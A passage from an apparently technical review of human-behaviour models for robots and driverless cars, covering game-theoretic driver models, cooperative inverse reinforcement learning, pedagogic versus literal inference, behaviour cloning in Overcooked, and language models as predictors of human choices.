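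*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, reports that the car influenced people at first but lost its influence over repeated encounters. Online participants learned to ignore its attempts to slow them down, and by the end they passed it significantly more often than at the start. Participants who drove in person learned to anticipate the car and avoid it. At the roundabout, people rarely yielded, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The design matches that of the 2022 paper, so the data may be older than the 2025 date suggests.

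A likely explanation is that the car was never committed to going. A car that avoids collisions will brake if the driver doesn't yield, and once drivers discover this, they have little reason to yield. In the doorway game, the robot gets 2 by going only if the person believes it would go even if that caused a collision. A safe robot wouldn't do that, so it can only benefit until people find out. Success with drivers who are new to the car, as in the earlier simulator studies, therefore doesn't establish how commuters would treat it after a month.

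### Which model fits real drivers

Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models using drone footage of naturally occurring traffic at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, with 3,649 vehicles, 264 pedestrians and 43,765 decision points. Every second, they set up a game around each turning car that covered the next five seconds. Drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then an exact trajectory. In every model, they choose the trajectory by simple rules, on the grounds that people can reason about a few manoeuvres but not about countless paths.

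The models differ in how drivers choose the manoeuvre. In the simplest family, drivers look only at the best or the worst that could happen to them. In the next, some drivers do this and the others respond to them, which is a form of quantal level-k. In the last, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium without randomising but make errors, and costly errors are rarer. If $u^*$ is the driver's reward in an equilibrium and $u(a)$ is what they would get from manoeuvre $a$ while the others kept to that equilibrium, then

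$$P(a)\propto\exp\big(-\beta\,\min\,[\,u^*-u(a)\,]\big)$$

where the minimum is over all the equilibria. This isn't a quantal response equilibrium, because drivers don't take one another's errors into account.

Equilibrium with these quantal errors fitted best overall, especially when the model assumed that drivers consider the extremes of what others might do as well as the typical path. It also did better in most of the tests on held-out data. But the version that assumed drivers imagine only one path for each manoeuvre predicted least accurately of all 25 models. If a car's computer has time to consider only one path, a level-k or non-strategic model is the better choice.

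The formula also fits behaviour too easily when a game has several equilibria. In the doorway game, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to another, so neither counts as an error, and the model gives each a probability of ½ however large $\beta$ is. The model is consistent with either action but can't predict which one the person will take. The good fit therefore doesn't show whether or how drivers choose between equilibria.

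Sarkar and Czarnecki found that the rationality coefficient varied more between situations than between models. For instance, drivers came much closer to the models' solutions when they were already turning right than when they were preparing to turn. No model was best in every situation, and for aggressive manoeuvres one of the simple, non-strategic models did better on average. All these results assume that every driver puts the same fixed weights on progress, safety and pedestrians, so differences in what drivers want count as errors.

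With Larson, they then tried to find a better level 0. Their "accommodating" driver waits if waiting seems safe enough and otherwise proceeds, while the "non-accommodating" driver prefers to proceed. Neither considers what the other driver wants. The table shows how often each model could match drivers' behaviour in 1,678 encounters in Canada and Germany between a turning car and an oncoming one.

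| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating level 0 | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Level 1, responding to the new level 0 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, accepting any action that is safe enough | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, accepting any path within the right manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |
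| Earlier quantal level-k model ($\beta=1$) | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

The simple rule did best, probably because most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic. They don't need to solve a game if a convention already determines who goes first. People may usually choose among equilibria by following conventions, in which case a robot would gain more from knowing the local rules than from deeper reasoning.

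The match rates make the more flexible models look better than they are, however, because each was fitted by adjusting how much safety a driver wanted. The first equilibrium model achieved its high rates only by assuming that drivers cared very little about safety, with average values between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Sarkar and colleagues consider the level-1 model more reasonable for that reason. The two level-0 rules together match every encounter, but only because one covers whatever the other doesn't. Sarkar and colleagues do not specify when a driver switches between them, so the rules describe behaviour but do not fully predict it.

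For planning, they propose that the car keep every model that fits the other driver's past moves and choose the action with the best worst-case result across those models. This is less cautious than guarding against everything the driver could physically do. In the doorway game, a robot that planned this way and couldn't rule out a level-2 person would yield, even if level 1 seemed more likely.

In simulated traffic, this planner and the level-1 model had higher average success rates than the equilibrium and earlier level-k models. The scenario that was hard for all of them has a car waiting in the middle of an intersection to turn left when the light turns yellow, while two oncoming drivers may speed up to get through. Success depended mostly on how much risk the drivers accepted, and a left-turning driver who wanted a wide safety margin could get stuck in the intersection.

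## People who act in order to show what they want

Someone who wants a robot's help may consider what it will infer from their behaviour. A literal person pursues their objective, while a pedagogic person picks actions that help an observer infer it. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal and uses Bayes' rule to infer their objective from their actions. A pragmatic robot does the same but assumes that the person is pedagogic.

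Suppose someone reaches for the right-hand of two cups standing close together. A straight reach takes the least effort, but for the first half of the movement an observer can't tell which cup they want. If they swing their hand out to the right first, the observer can tell sooner. Roboticists call a movement legible if it reveals its goal early, and predictable if it is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa drew this distinction in 2013 for robots whose movements people have to interpret, and it applies equally when a person moves and a robot watches.

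In numbers, suppose that swinging outwards costs 1 unit of effort more than reaching straight, and that swinging towards the wrong cup first costs 3 more. The literal person follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$. The pedagogic person chooses a movement $\xi$ with probability

$$P_{\text{ped}}(\xi\mid\theta)\propto b_{\text{lit}}(\theta\mid\xi)^{\alpha}$$

where $b_{\text{lit}}$ is the belief a literal robot would form after seeing $\xi$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the person favours informative movements. The table uses $\alpha=2$ and a robot that starts with equal belief in both cups.

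| Start of the movement | Literal person wanting the right cup | Literal robot's belief in the right cup | Pedagogic person wanting the right cup | Pragmatic robot's belief in the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Swings right | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Swings left | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The pedagogic person, who acts partly to show what they want, swings outwards about three times as often as the literal person, who acts only to get it. The pragmatic robot assumes the person is pedagogic, so seeing the swing makes it more certain of what they want.

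### How people demonstrate a task

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the pedagogic person in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016. They tested it on 60 people, who moved through a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other for how well a partner did after watching them. On the trials where the direction of approach could distinguish the goals, the second group chose the more revealing approach an average of 1.8 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first. The second group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

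In a second experiment, the grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible objectives. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it visited more of the safe colours and walked back and forth over them. On average, the second group revisited tiles 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times for the first. A standard IRL algorithm that assumed nothing about teaching learned the objective better from the second group's routes. Both groups won about the same number of points.

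### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that the robot only watches, so it doesn't model a person who acts in order to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both act at each step and receive the same reward $r_\theta(s,a_H,a_R)$, where $s$ is the state, $a_H$ is the person's action and $a_R$ is the robot's. Only the person knows $\theta$, the parameters of the reward. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and sees everything the person does. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot, that maximises the expected total reward.

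The robot's aim is fixed from the start as getting the person what they want. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it will fetch coffee for them rather than seek coffee for itself. Neither side gets a separate reward for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because both get more reward when the robot knows more about what the person wants.

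Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that a person's best action when working with a robot can differ from their best action alone. The person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

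Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects them to act this way concludes that $\theta$ is below ½, uses the average, ¼, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

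Two staples give a total reward of $92(1-\theta)$ and one of each gives 51, so the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's responses are still optimal given this policy, so the two policies are in equilibrium. The advantage in this example is small, averaging about 0.4% of the total reward over all values of $\theta$, because most people have stronger preferences.

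The difference was easier to see in a simulated navigation task. The robot ran maximum-entropy IRL on a demonstration and then had to navigate from a random starting point. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who took into account how the robot learned visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the second kind of demonstration. It learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise, which helps to tell objectives apart, as in the tray example.

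### Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

Computing the best pair of policies is hard because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the person chooses actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the policies need to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief, but their method assumes that the person and the robot coordinate perfectly, as if they had agreed on their policies beforehand.

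Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfectly rational person with a Boltzmann-rational one. The person sees the robot's action $a_R$ before choosing, and the robot then updates its belief $b$:

$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R,\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b,a_H,a_R)},\qquad b'(\theta)\propto \pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R,\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

$$Q_\theta(s,b,a_H,a_R)=r_\theta(s,a_H,a_R)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_\theta(s',b',a_H',a_R')\big]$$

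The robot's next action $a_R'$ is the one with the highest expected Q-value under $b'$. The Q-value depends on the new belief $b'$, so an action is worth more to the person if it leaves the robot better informed. But $b'$ also depends on the Q-values, through $\pi_H$. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step, searching at each step for Q-values and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Unlike the pedagogic person in the cup example, the person in this model cares about being understood only to the extent that it leads to better help.

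More than one solution may exist. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, pressing blue for red works as long as the robot interprets it that way. People tend to settle on the more natural convention of matching the colours, but both conventions solve the equations equally well.

Fisac and colleagues tested the solution only on simulated people, in a kitchen where the robot has to infer which recipe the person wants. In one case, the person wants soup but the robot's best guess is salad. When the person waits on the second turn, a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. A literal robot given the same actions fails to work out the recipe.

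With four recipes and $\beta=5$, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. With $\beta=1$, the figures were 29% and 24%, because a person who acts that randomly can hardly signal what they want. In each case, the robot had the correct model of the simulated person, which a robot in a real kitchen could not count on.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that can solve larger versions of the game. Earlier methods considered every possible rule linking recipes to the person's actions. This method calculates the person's response directly from the robot's plan, which cut the time for a three-recipe problem from 395 seconds to 0.1 seconds.

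### When the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching

A robot usually can't tell whether someone is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is safer to assume that the person isn't teaching, as a literal robot does, or that they are, as a pragmatic robot does. They call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic". In their example, a robot tries to learn from watching someone walk whether walking on the grass is acceptable. It knows that the pavement always is, and the two routes are otherwise equally good. If the grass is acceptable, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person crosses the grass to show that it is. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement.

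Suppose that the pedagogic person remembers to cross the grass 19 times in 20, and that the robot initially treats both answers as equally likely. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot assigns a 33% probability to the grass being acceptable, and a pragmatic robot assigns 5%. The table shows the average log loss for the four pairings, where lower is better and a robot that saw nothing would score 0.69.

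| Person | Robot | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.10 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.23 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.79 |

A literal robot draws too weak a conclusion from a pedagogic person's actions, and a pragmatic robot draws too strong a conclusion from a literal person's actions. In this example, the pragmatic robot would have done better if it had not observed the literal person at all.

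Milli and Dragan prove that the order in the table holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The proof has three steps:

- With a pedagogic person, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to such a person.
- With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one, because teaching is meant to improve the result.
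- With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that person.

The literal robot's worst case is therefore never worse than the pragmatic robot's, but the proof doesn't show which robot does better on average. In the grass example, the literal robot does better by 0.31 if the person is literal, and the pragmatic robot does better by 0.13 if the person is pedagogic. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if more than about 70% of people are pedagogic. In another task, the pragmatic robot's advantage could be the larger of the two.

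The proof also has premises that may fail. Each robot must have an accurate model of the person it is designed for, and the person's idea of teaching must help a literal robot, which may require the person to know how the robot learns. Malik and colleagues' simulations satisfy the first premise, because the simulated people were noisy and the robot modelled their noise correctly. With four recipes, the four pairings succeeded 97%, 75%, 48% and 41% of the time, in the same order as the table.

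Milli and Dragan then used the routes that real people had taken across Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. The robot had to guess which of the eight objectives was right. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. The literal robot also learned more from people who were trying to teach, as the theory assumes. But even with those people, the pragmatic robot did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one, whereas in simulation it had been clearly better.

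This suggests that people who try to teach don't do it the way the model assumes. The model rewards them, on top of their points, for every increase in the literal robot's belief in the right objective. It fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

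A model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices predicted the participants' behaviour much better, but it didn't make the pragmatic robot's guesses any more accurate. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of two kinds of person and nine observed actions. Three of the nine are the same action, which both kinds sometimes take, and two of the three people who take it are of the second kind. One model makes this action equally likely for both kinds, so a robot can't use it to tell them apart. The other model makes it twice as likely for the second kind, which gives the right odds, but it badly underestimates how often people of that kind do something else. The first model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does, but the second gives a higher probability to the people's true kinds (4/27 compared with 1/8). The paper prints one factor too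 many for the second model, but its conclusion holds.

### What people do when they know how the robot learns

The participants in the tile experiment were teaching another person, and people may teach a robot differently. Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary pilot study, in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They described the pragmatic robot to participants as a "student" that expected to be taught, and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching.

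The two robots succeeded about equally often with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Yet many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she always tried to eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If that is typical, people may teach whether or not the robot expects it, which would favour the pragmatic robot. But ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds, the task took only two steps, and the labels may have encouraged everyone to teach.

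Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to the objection that pragmatic robots depend too much on people actually teaching. They argue that such robots leave people more in control even if the model is inaccurate. In their example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place on a structure. Of the two designs, one needs both blocks at the side and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

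Suppose the person wants the first design, but the robot gives it a probability of 20%. The person places a block at the side. A literal robot calculates that someone who wanted the second design would have done this half the time, so it raises the probability of the first design only to 33% and puts the last block on top. If the person had put their own block on top, the first design would have been impossible, so nothing they do can get them the structure they want, however rational the robot assumes they are.

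A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second design would have put their block on top, because that would make their choice clear. It therefore takes a block at the side as a signal for the first design and completes that design. The person gives up nothing by signalling, since the second design can start with either block. For games with this property, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies.

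The reply changes the standard of comparison without contradicting Milli and Dragan. If people in this example are literal and a fifth of them want the first design, the literal robot builds the right structure 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot does so only 60% of the time, because half of those who want the second design start at the side. But anyone who learns the pragmatic robot's convention can get either design, while the fifth who want the first design can never get it from the literal robot.

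The result also assumes that people choose almost perfectly. The signal works because a literal robot that sometimes errs is less likely to err after a block on top, and the person has to notice this small advantage. If both have a rationality coefficient of 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the first design from 20% to only 31%, so it still builds the wrong structure. If the person's coefficient is 5, the belief reaches 71%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations, so it is not known whether real users would pick up the convention.

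## Models learned from data without an assumed objective

All the models so far start from an objective and add a rule for how people pursue it. A designer with enough recordings of people can leave out both. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which treats prediction as a classification task: the input is a situation and the label is the action that somebody took in it. If $\pi_\phi$ is a neural network with adjustable weights $\phi$, and the recordings contain $N$ pairs of a state $s_i$ and an action $a_i$, the designer looks for the weights that minimise the average log loss:

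$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\phi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Trajectory forecasting networks take the recent positions of a pedestrian or car, often with a map and the positions of others nearby, and output probable future positions. Rudenko and colleagues divide such methods into sequential ones, which predict one step and then use that prediction as input for the next, and non-sequential ones, which model whole paths at once. Language models can also serve as models of human behaviour. A designer can describe a situation to a language model and prompt it to predict what a person would do, or train it further on records of people's choices.

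### What these models assume instead of rationality

These methods rely on future situations resembling those in the training data, and on people behaving in them as the recorded people did. None of the methods requires people to choose well.

In the tray example, suppose half the people in a building have $w=1$ and half have $w=4$, all with $\beta=1$. Together they take the short route on 43% of trips, and a model cloned from enough of those trips will predict 43%. If a cabinet then blocks part of the dry route, so that it takes 8 seconds, people will take the short route on 73% of trips. The cloned model has no data on 8-second routes. If route length isn't among its inputs, it will still predict 43%; otherwise, its prediction depends on how the network extrapolates.

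The prediction also doesn't show what people want. The short route would have the same 43% share if everyone minded the patch moderately, with $w=2.3$, instead of half the people minding it a lot. A robot that only has to keep out of the way can ignore this difference, but one deciding whether to mop the patch might need to know which is true. The model contains no $\theta$, so the robot has no candidate objectives to update with Bayes' rule.

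A cloned model's own errors can also lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose it gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and that after one error every later step is wrong too. Over 20 steps it will get about 2 wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if one error didn't lead to others. Over 40 steps it will get about 7 wrong. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

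### Theory of mind against black-box models in driving

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), measured how much an assumed objective helps a driverless car. The car is in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a human driver behind. The car does best by merging into the left lane in front of the driver, who then has to slow down.

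The "theory of mind" model assumes that the driver knows the robot car's plan and maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars. The robot car learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot car's plan. Both models first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road. The driver was a program, and in the first experiment it matched the theory-of-mind model exactly.

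| Model | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Driver near a car at constant speed | Good from the start, then better |
| Black box | The same | No improvement |
| Black box | The car's own encounters with the driver | No improvement |
| Black box | Its own encounters plus some in which the car acts optimally | Catches up, with about ten times the data |

The theory-of-mind model included a penalty for being close to another car, so even before it had any data on merging, it predicted that the driver would make room. The network had learned from a driver with nobody to react to, so it predicted no reaction, and the robot car waited for the driver to pass. Because the robot car never tried to merge in front, it never collected data on a driver making room. A method that learned to drive without modelling the driver needed several orders of magnitude more data and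 still did much worse.

Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in eight ways, for example by giving it blind spots, making it plan only one step ahead or making it try to stay in front of the robot car. In most of these tests the theory-of-mind model did better with little data, and the network usually matched it with more data but did not surpass it. The theory-of-mind model's advantage was partly luck. It wrongly predicted that the driver trying to stay in front would slow down a lot, so the robot car merged. With a correct prediction, the robot car would have waited, because its planner looked only a short way ahead, and it would have earned less reward in the long run.

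Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to do better on average if they have enough data. Their experiment shows how valuable a roughly correct assumption can be, but it provides no evidence on whether real drivers satisfy it. An earlier version of the task, in which the car came up behind a driver to make them change lane, revealed little about the models because most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

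### Partners trained with a human model in Overcooked

Wrong expectations about another player do more damage in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an agent expects the other player to play perfectly, but that player makes a mistake. The agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 in the competitive game, but plans for 8 and gets 1 in the cooperative game.

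To test this on a larger scale, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can make soup without the other's help.

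Carroll and colleagues recorded between 12 and 17 games by pairs of people on each layout and cloned a model from half of them. They used reinforcement learning to train one agent with this model as its partner. They trained two other kinds of agent without human data, one by self-play with copies of itself and the other with a small population of agents. In the simulated tests, a second model, cloned from the remaining games, stood in for a person. The agents trained without human data scored very well with themselves but far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first cloned model scored much better with the stand-in than they did.

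In a study with 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent, the advantage was smaller. The agent trained with a human model outscored the self-play and population-trained agents on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent ($p=0.01$) and the population-trained one ($p<0.01$). But this analysis left out 41 games, many of them because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When Carroll and colleagues put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p=0.06$), while the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant. Robots will meet people who behave this way, so the second analysis is arguably more realistic.

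The cloned model didn't have to be very good to produce these results. It sometimes repeated an action that achieved nothing, such as walking into the other player, so Carroll and colleagues made it act at random after three steps in the same position. Unlike real people, it couldn't adapt to its partner. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people's adaptation helped the self-play agents most, since people learned to work around those agents' fixed habits.

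A planning algorithm was more sensitive to the model's errors. It worked well when it had an exact copy of the simulated partner. When it planned with the first cloned model but played with the second, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both models were trained on the same kind of recordings, so they were probably more similar to each other than either was to a real person. The planner also had both models always take their most probable action, which made loops harder to escape.

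Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that training with a cloned model might help only because it exposes the agent to more varied situations, but they think this unlikely because population training also adds variety and did no better than self-play. A later paper, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), gives the idea more support. It tested four agents with 25 people. On one layout, the agent designed to handle many conventions scored higher with the participants than an expert human partner did ($p=0.045$).

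Variety among training partners doesn't help if they all have the same objective. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a population of partners adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. Tests against cloned models won't reveal this kind of failure unless the recorded players had such preferences. Some later work, including *BCR-DRL* (2024), still uses Carroll and colleagues' cloned models in place of people.

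### Errors that are consistent over time

Both kinds of model have a weakness that the other lacks. A cloned model needs recordings from the task itself, while a Boltzmann model needs none but treats each mistake as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tried to combine their advantages by applying the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi)\propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

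$J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $P_0$ is a starting distribution that gives more weight to people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. The person picks a policy once and keeps to it. Better policies are more probable, but someone who picks a poor one repeats the same mistakes, so the robot can learn to expect them.

Suppose the robot in the tray example knows that the person has $w=4$ and that $\beta=1$. The table uses Laidlaw and Dragan's starting distribution and counts the reward of a single trip.

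| Short trips seen so far | Next trip short, Boltzmann model | Next trip short, policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

The robot has to know $w$, because otherwise the person's repeated trips across the wet patch would also suggest that they don't mind wet floors. It doesn't have to know why the person makes these trips.

In a larger task, there are too many possible policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a network that takes 1,000 random numbers as an extra input, so each set of numbers produces a different policy. The training rewarded policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. They then simulated games by 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the game so far. Neither step used human data, although both needed the reward function.

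The policy distribution adapted to each person within a game of about three minutes. In tests on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of real people in three layouts, it predicted actions nearly as well as a model cloned from other people's games. The ordinary Boltzmann model was no better than random guessing.

Results in an appendix reduce that contrast. Most actions in the recordings are "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting "stay". For this reason, even a version with no information about the reward seemed about as accurate as the cloned model. With those actions removed, the Boltzmann model did better, though still worse than the other two. The policy distribution was only slightly less accurate than the cloned model, even though it wasn't trained on any recordings, which supports the idea that people's errors are consistent.

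Laidlaw and Dragan also trained cooking partners with each model. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model on all three layouts, but the partners played only with a cloned model, not with people. Giving them a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the policy distribution's main advantage is that it learns from those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with a memory may be harder to train.

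Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a smaller change that lets $\beta$ vary with the situation. The resulting model can describe someone who is careless in one part of the kitchen, but not someone who always takes the longer way round, because that would require a negative $\beta$.

### Language models as models of people

Language models learn from large amounts of text about people, so they might predict behaviour in situations that a robot has no recordings of. For example, the construction robot that infers a partner's hidden goal relies on a language model to list what someone with each goal would do. This works only if the model accurately predicts how people choose.

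In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five language models from 2024 which gamble a person would choose, and compared the answers with people's choices and with the rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

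| Source of the answers | Correlation with the rational rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, answering directly | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The two GPT models predicted almost perfectly rational choices when they reasoned step by step. When GPT-4-Turbo answered directly, it sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were.

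Part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.94 comes from the method. The figure for people uses the share who chose each gamble, which is often somewhere in the middle, while a model reasoning step by step gave one answer per problem. But the method doesn't explain the whole gap, because Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models to estimate the shares.

They also had models infer people's preferences from their choices, using 47 choices from an earlier psychology experiment. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. People also tend to treat others as rational when interpreting their behaviour. A robot that used such a model might therefore interpret actions much as a bystander would and make the same mistakes.

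Newer language models often make rational choices themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average and 3% of the time when it was worth less. The older GPT-4o-mini took it 83% and 54% of the time. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most models beat human participants, and in a card-choosing task they learned faster and chose less randomly.

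The trend depends on the kind of question. Bini and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models answer more like people when the task is about preferences, but often rationally when it is about beliefs. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a prospect-theory model with four parameters predicts the risky choices of reasoning models almost perfectly, but is much less accurate for conversational models. These studies are relevant to designs in which a language model simulates a person. However, a model that chooses rationally may still correctly predict that people won't, so the studies don't establish whether the newest models overestimate how rational people are, as the 2024 models did.

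A language model may also match people's choices for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of products such as a chef's knife. Some questions presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a treat. On average, the models chose it more than twice as often.

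Sun and colleagues were testing a theory that people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers could measure both changes in ten of the models, and found them together in only 26% of the combinations of model and wording. A model that doesn't show both changes might imitate shoppers well at today's prices but badly when prices change. However, no people answered the same questions, so the models were compared only with the theory and earlier research on consumers.

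Training a language model on human choices can make it better at predicting them. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) notes that the internal representations of one large model predicted risky choices poorly without such training. Liu and colleagues cite work by Binz and Schulz, who trained a language model on human choices between gambles and got results similar to those of simpler machine-learning models. The trained model is again a cloned model, and choosing between gambles with stated probabilities is very different from reaching for a cup.

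### How accurate a model has to be

Better predictions don't always produce better robot behaviour, as the merging car showed. *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) therefore asks which parts of human behaviour a model has to get right, and how accurately. It judges a model by whether the interaction is safe, efficient and satisfying for the person. The more the outcome depends on some aspect of behaviour, the more accurately the model has to capture it.

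In the doorway game, the robot should go if the person's probability of going is below 1/3. If the real probability is 0.25 and the model predicts 0.05, the large error is harmless because the robot goes either way. If the real probability is 0.36 and the model predicts 0.30, the smaller error makes the robot go when it should yield, for an average loss of 0.16.

The required accuracy also depends on the stakes. If the robot lost 400 points in a collision instead of 4, it should go only if the person's probability of going were below 0.5%. If a model predicted 0.4% when the truth was 1%, the robot would lose 2 points per encounter on average, as much as it could gain by going first. Such an error is hard to detect, because someone who goes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never going in 100 recorded encounters.

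Markkula and Dogar similarly argue that a driverless car may need only a simple model, which keeps speeds and distances within normal ranges, to follow another car smoothly. But if the modelled driver never brakes late or too hard, as human drivers sometimes do, the car may not be defensive enough. For lane changes and merging, they suggest that a model must also include consistent goals, signals, responses to other drivers' signals, and local rules about who goes first. They present this list as a hypothesis to be tested.

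They propose simplifying one aspect of the model at a time and observing whether the interaction turns out differently. Researchers could do this in simulation, or by having people interact with robots or virtual humans that the model controls. For example, if removing signals from a model of merging drivers caused more near misses, but removing the details of how drivers divide their attention changed nothing, designers would know to model the signals carefully. The result would apply only to that kind of interaction. Carroll and colleagues' study partly fits this design, since they changed the human model and measured the team's score, but they replaced the whole model at once.

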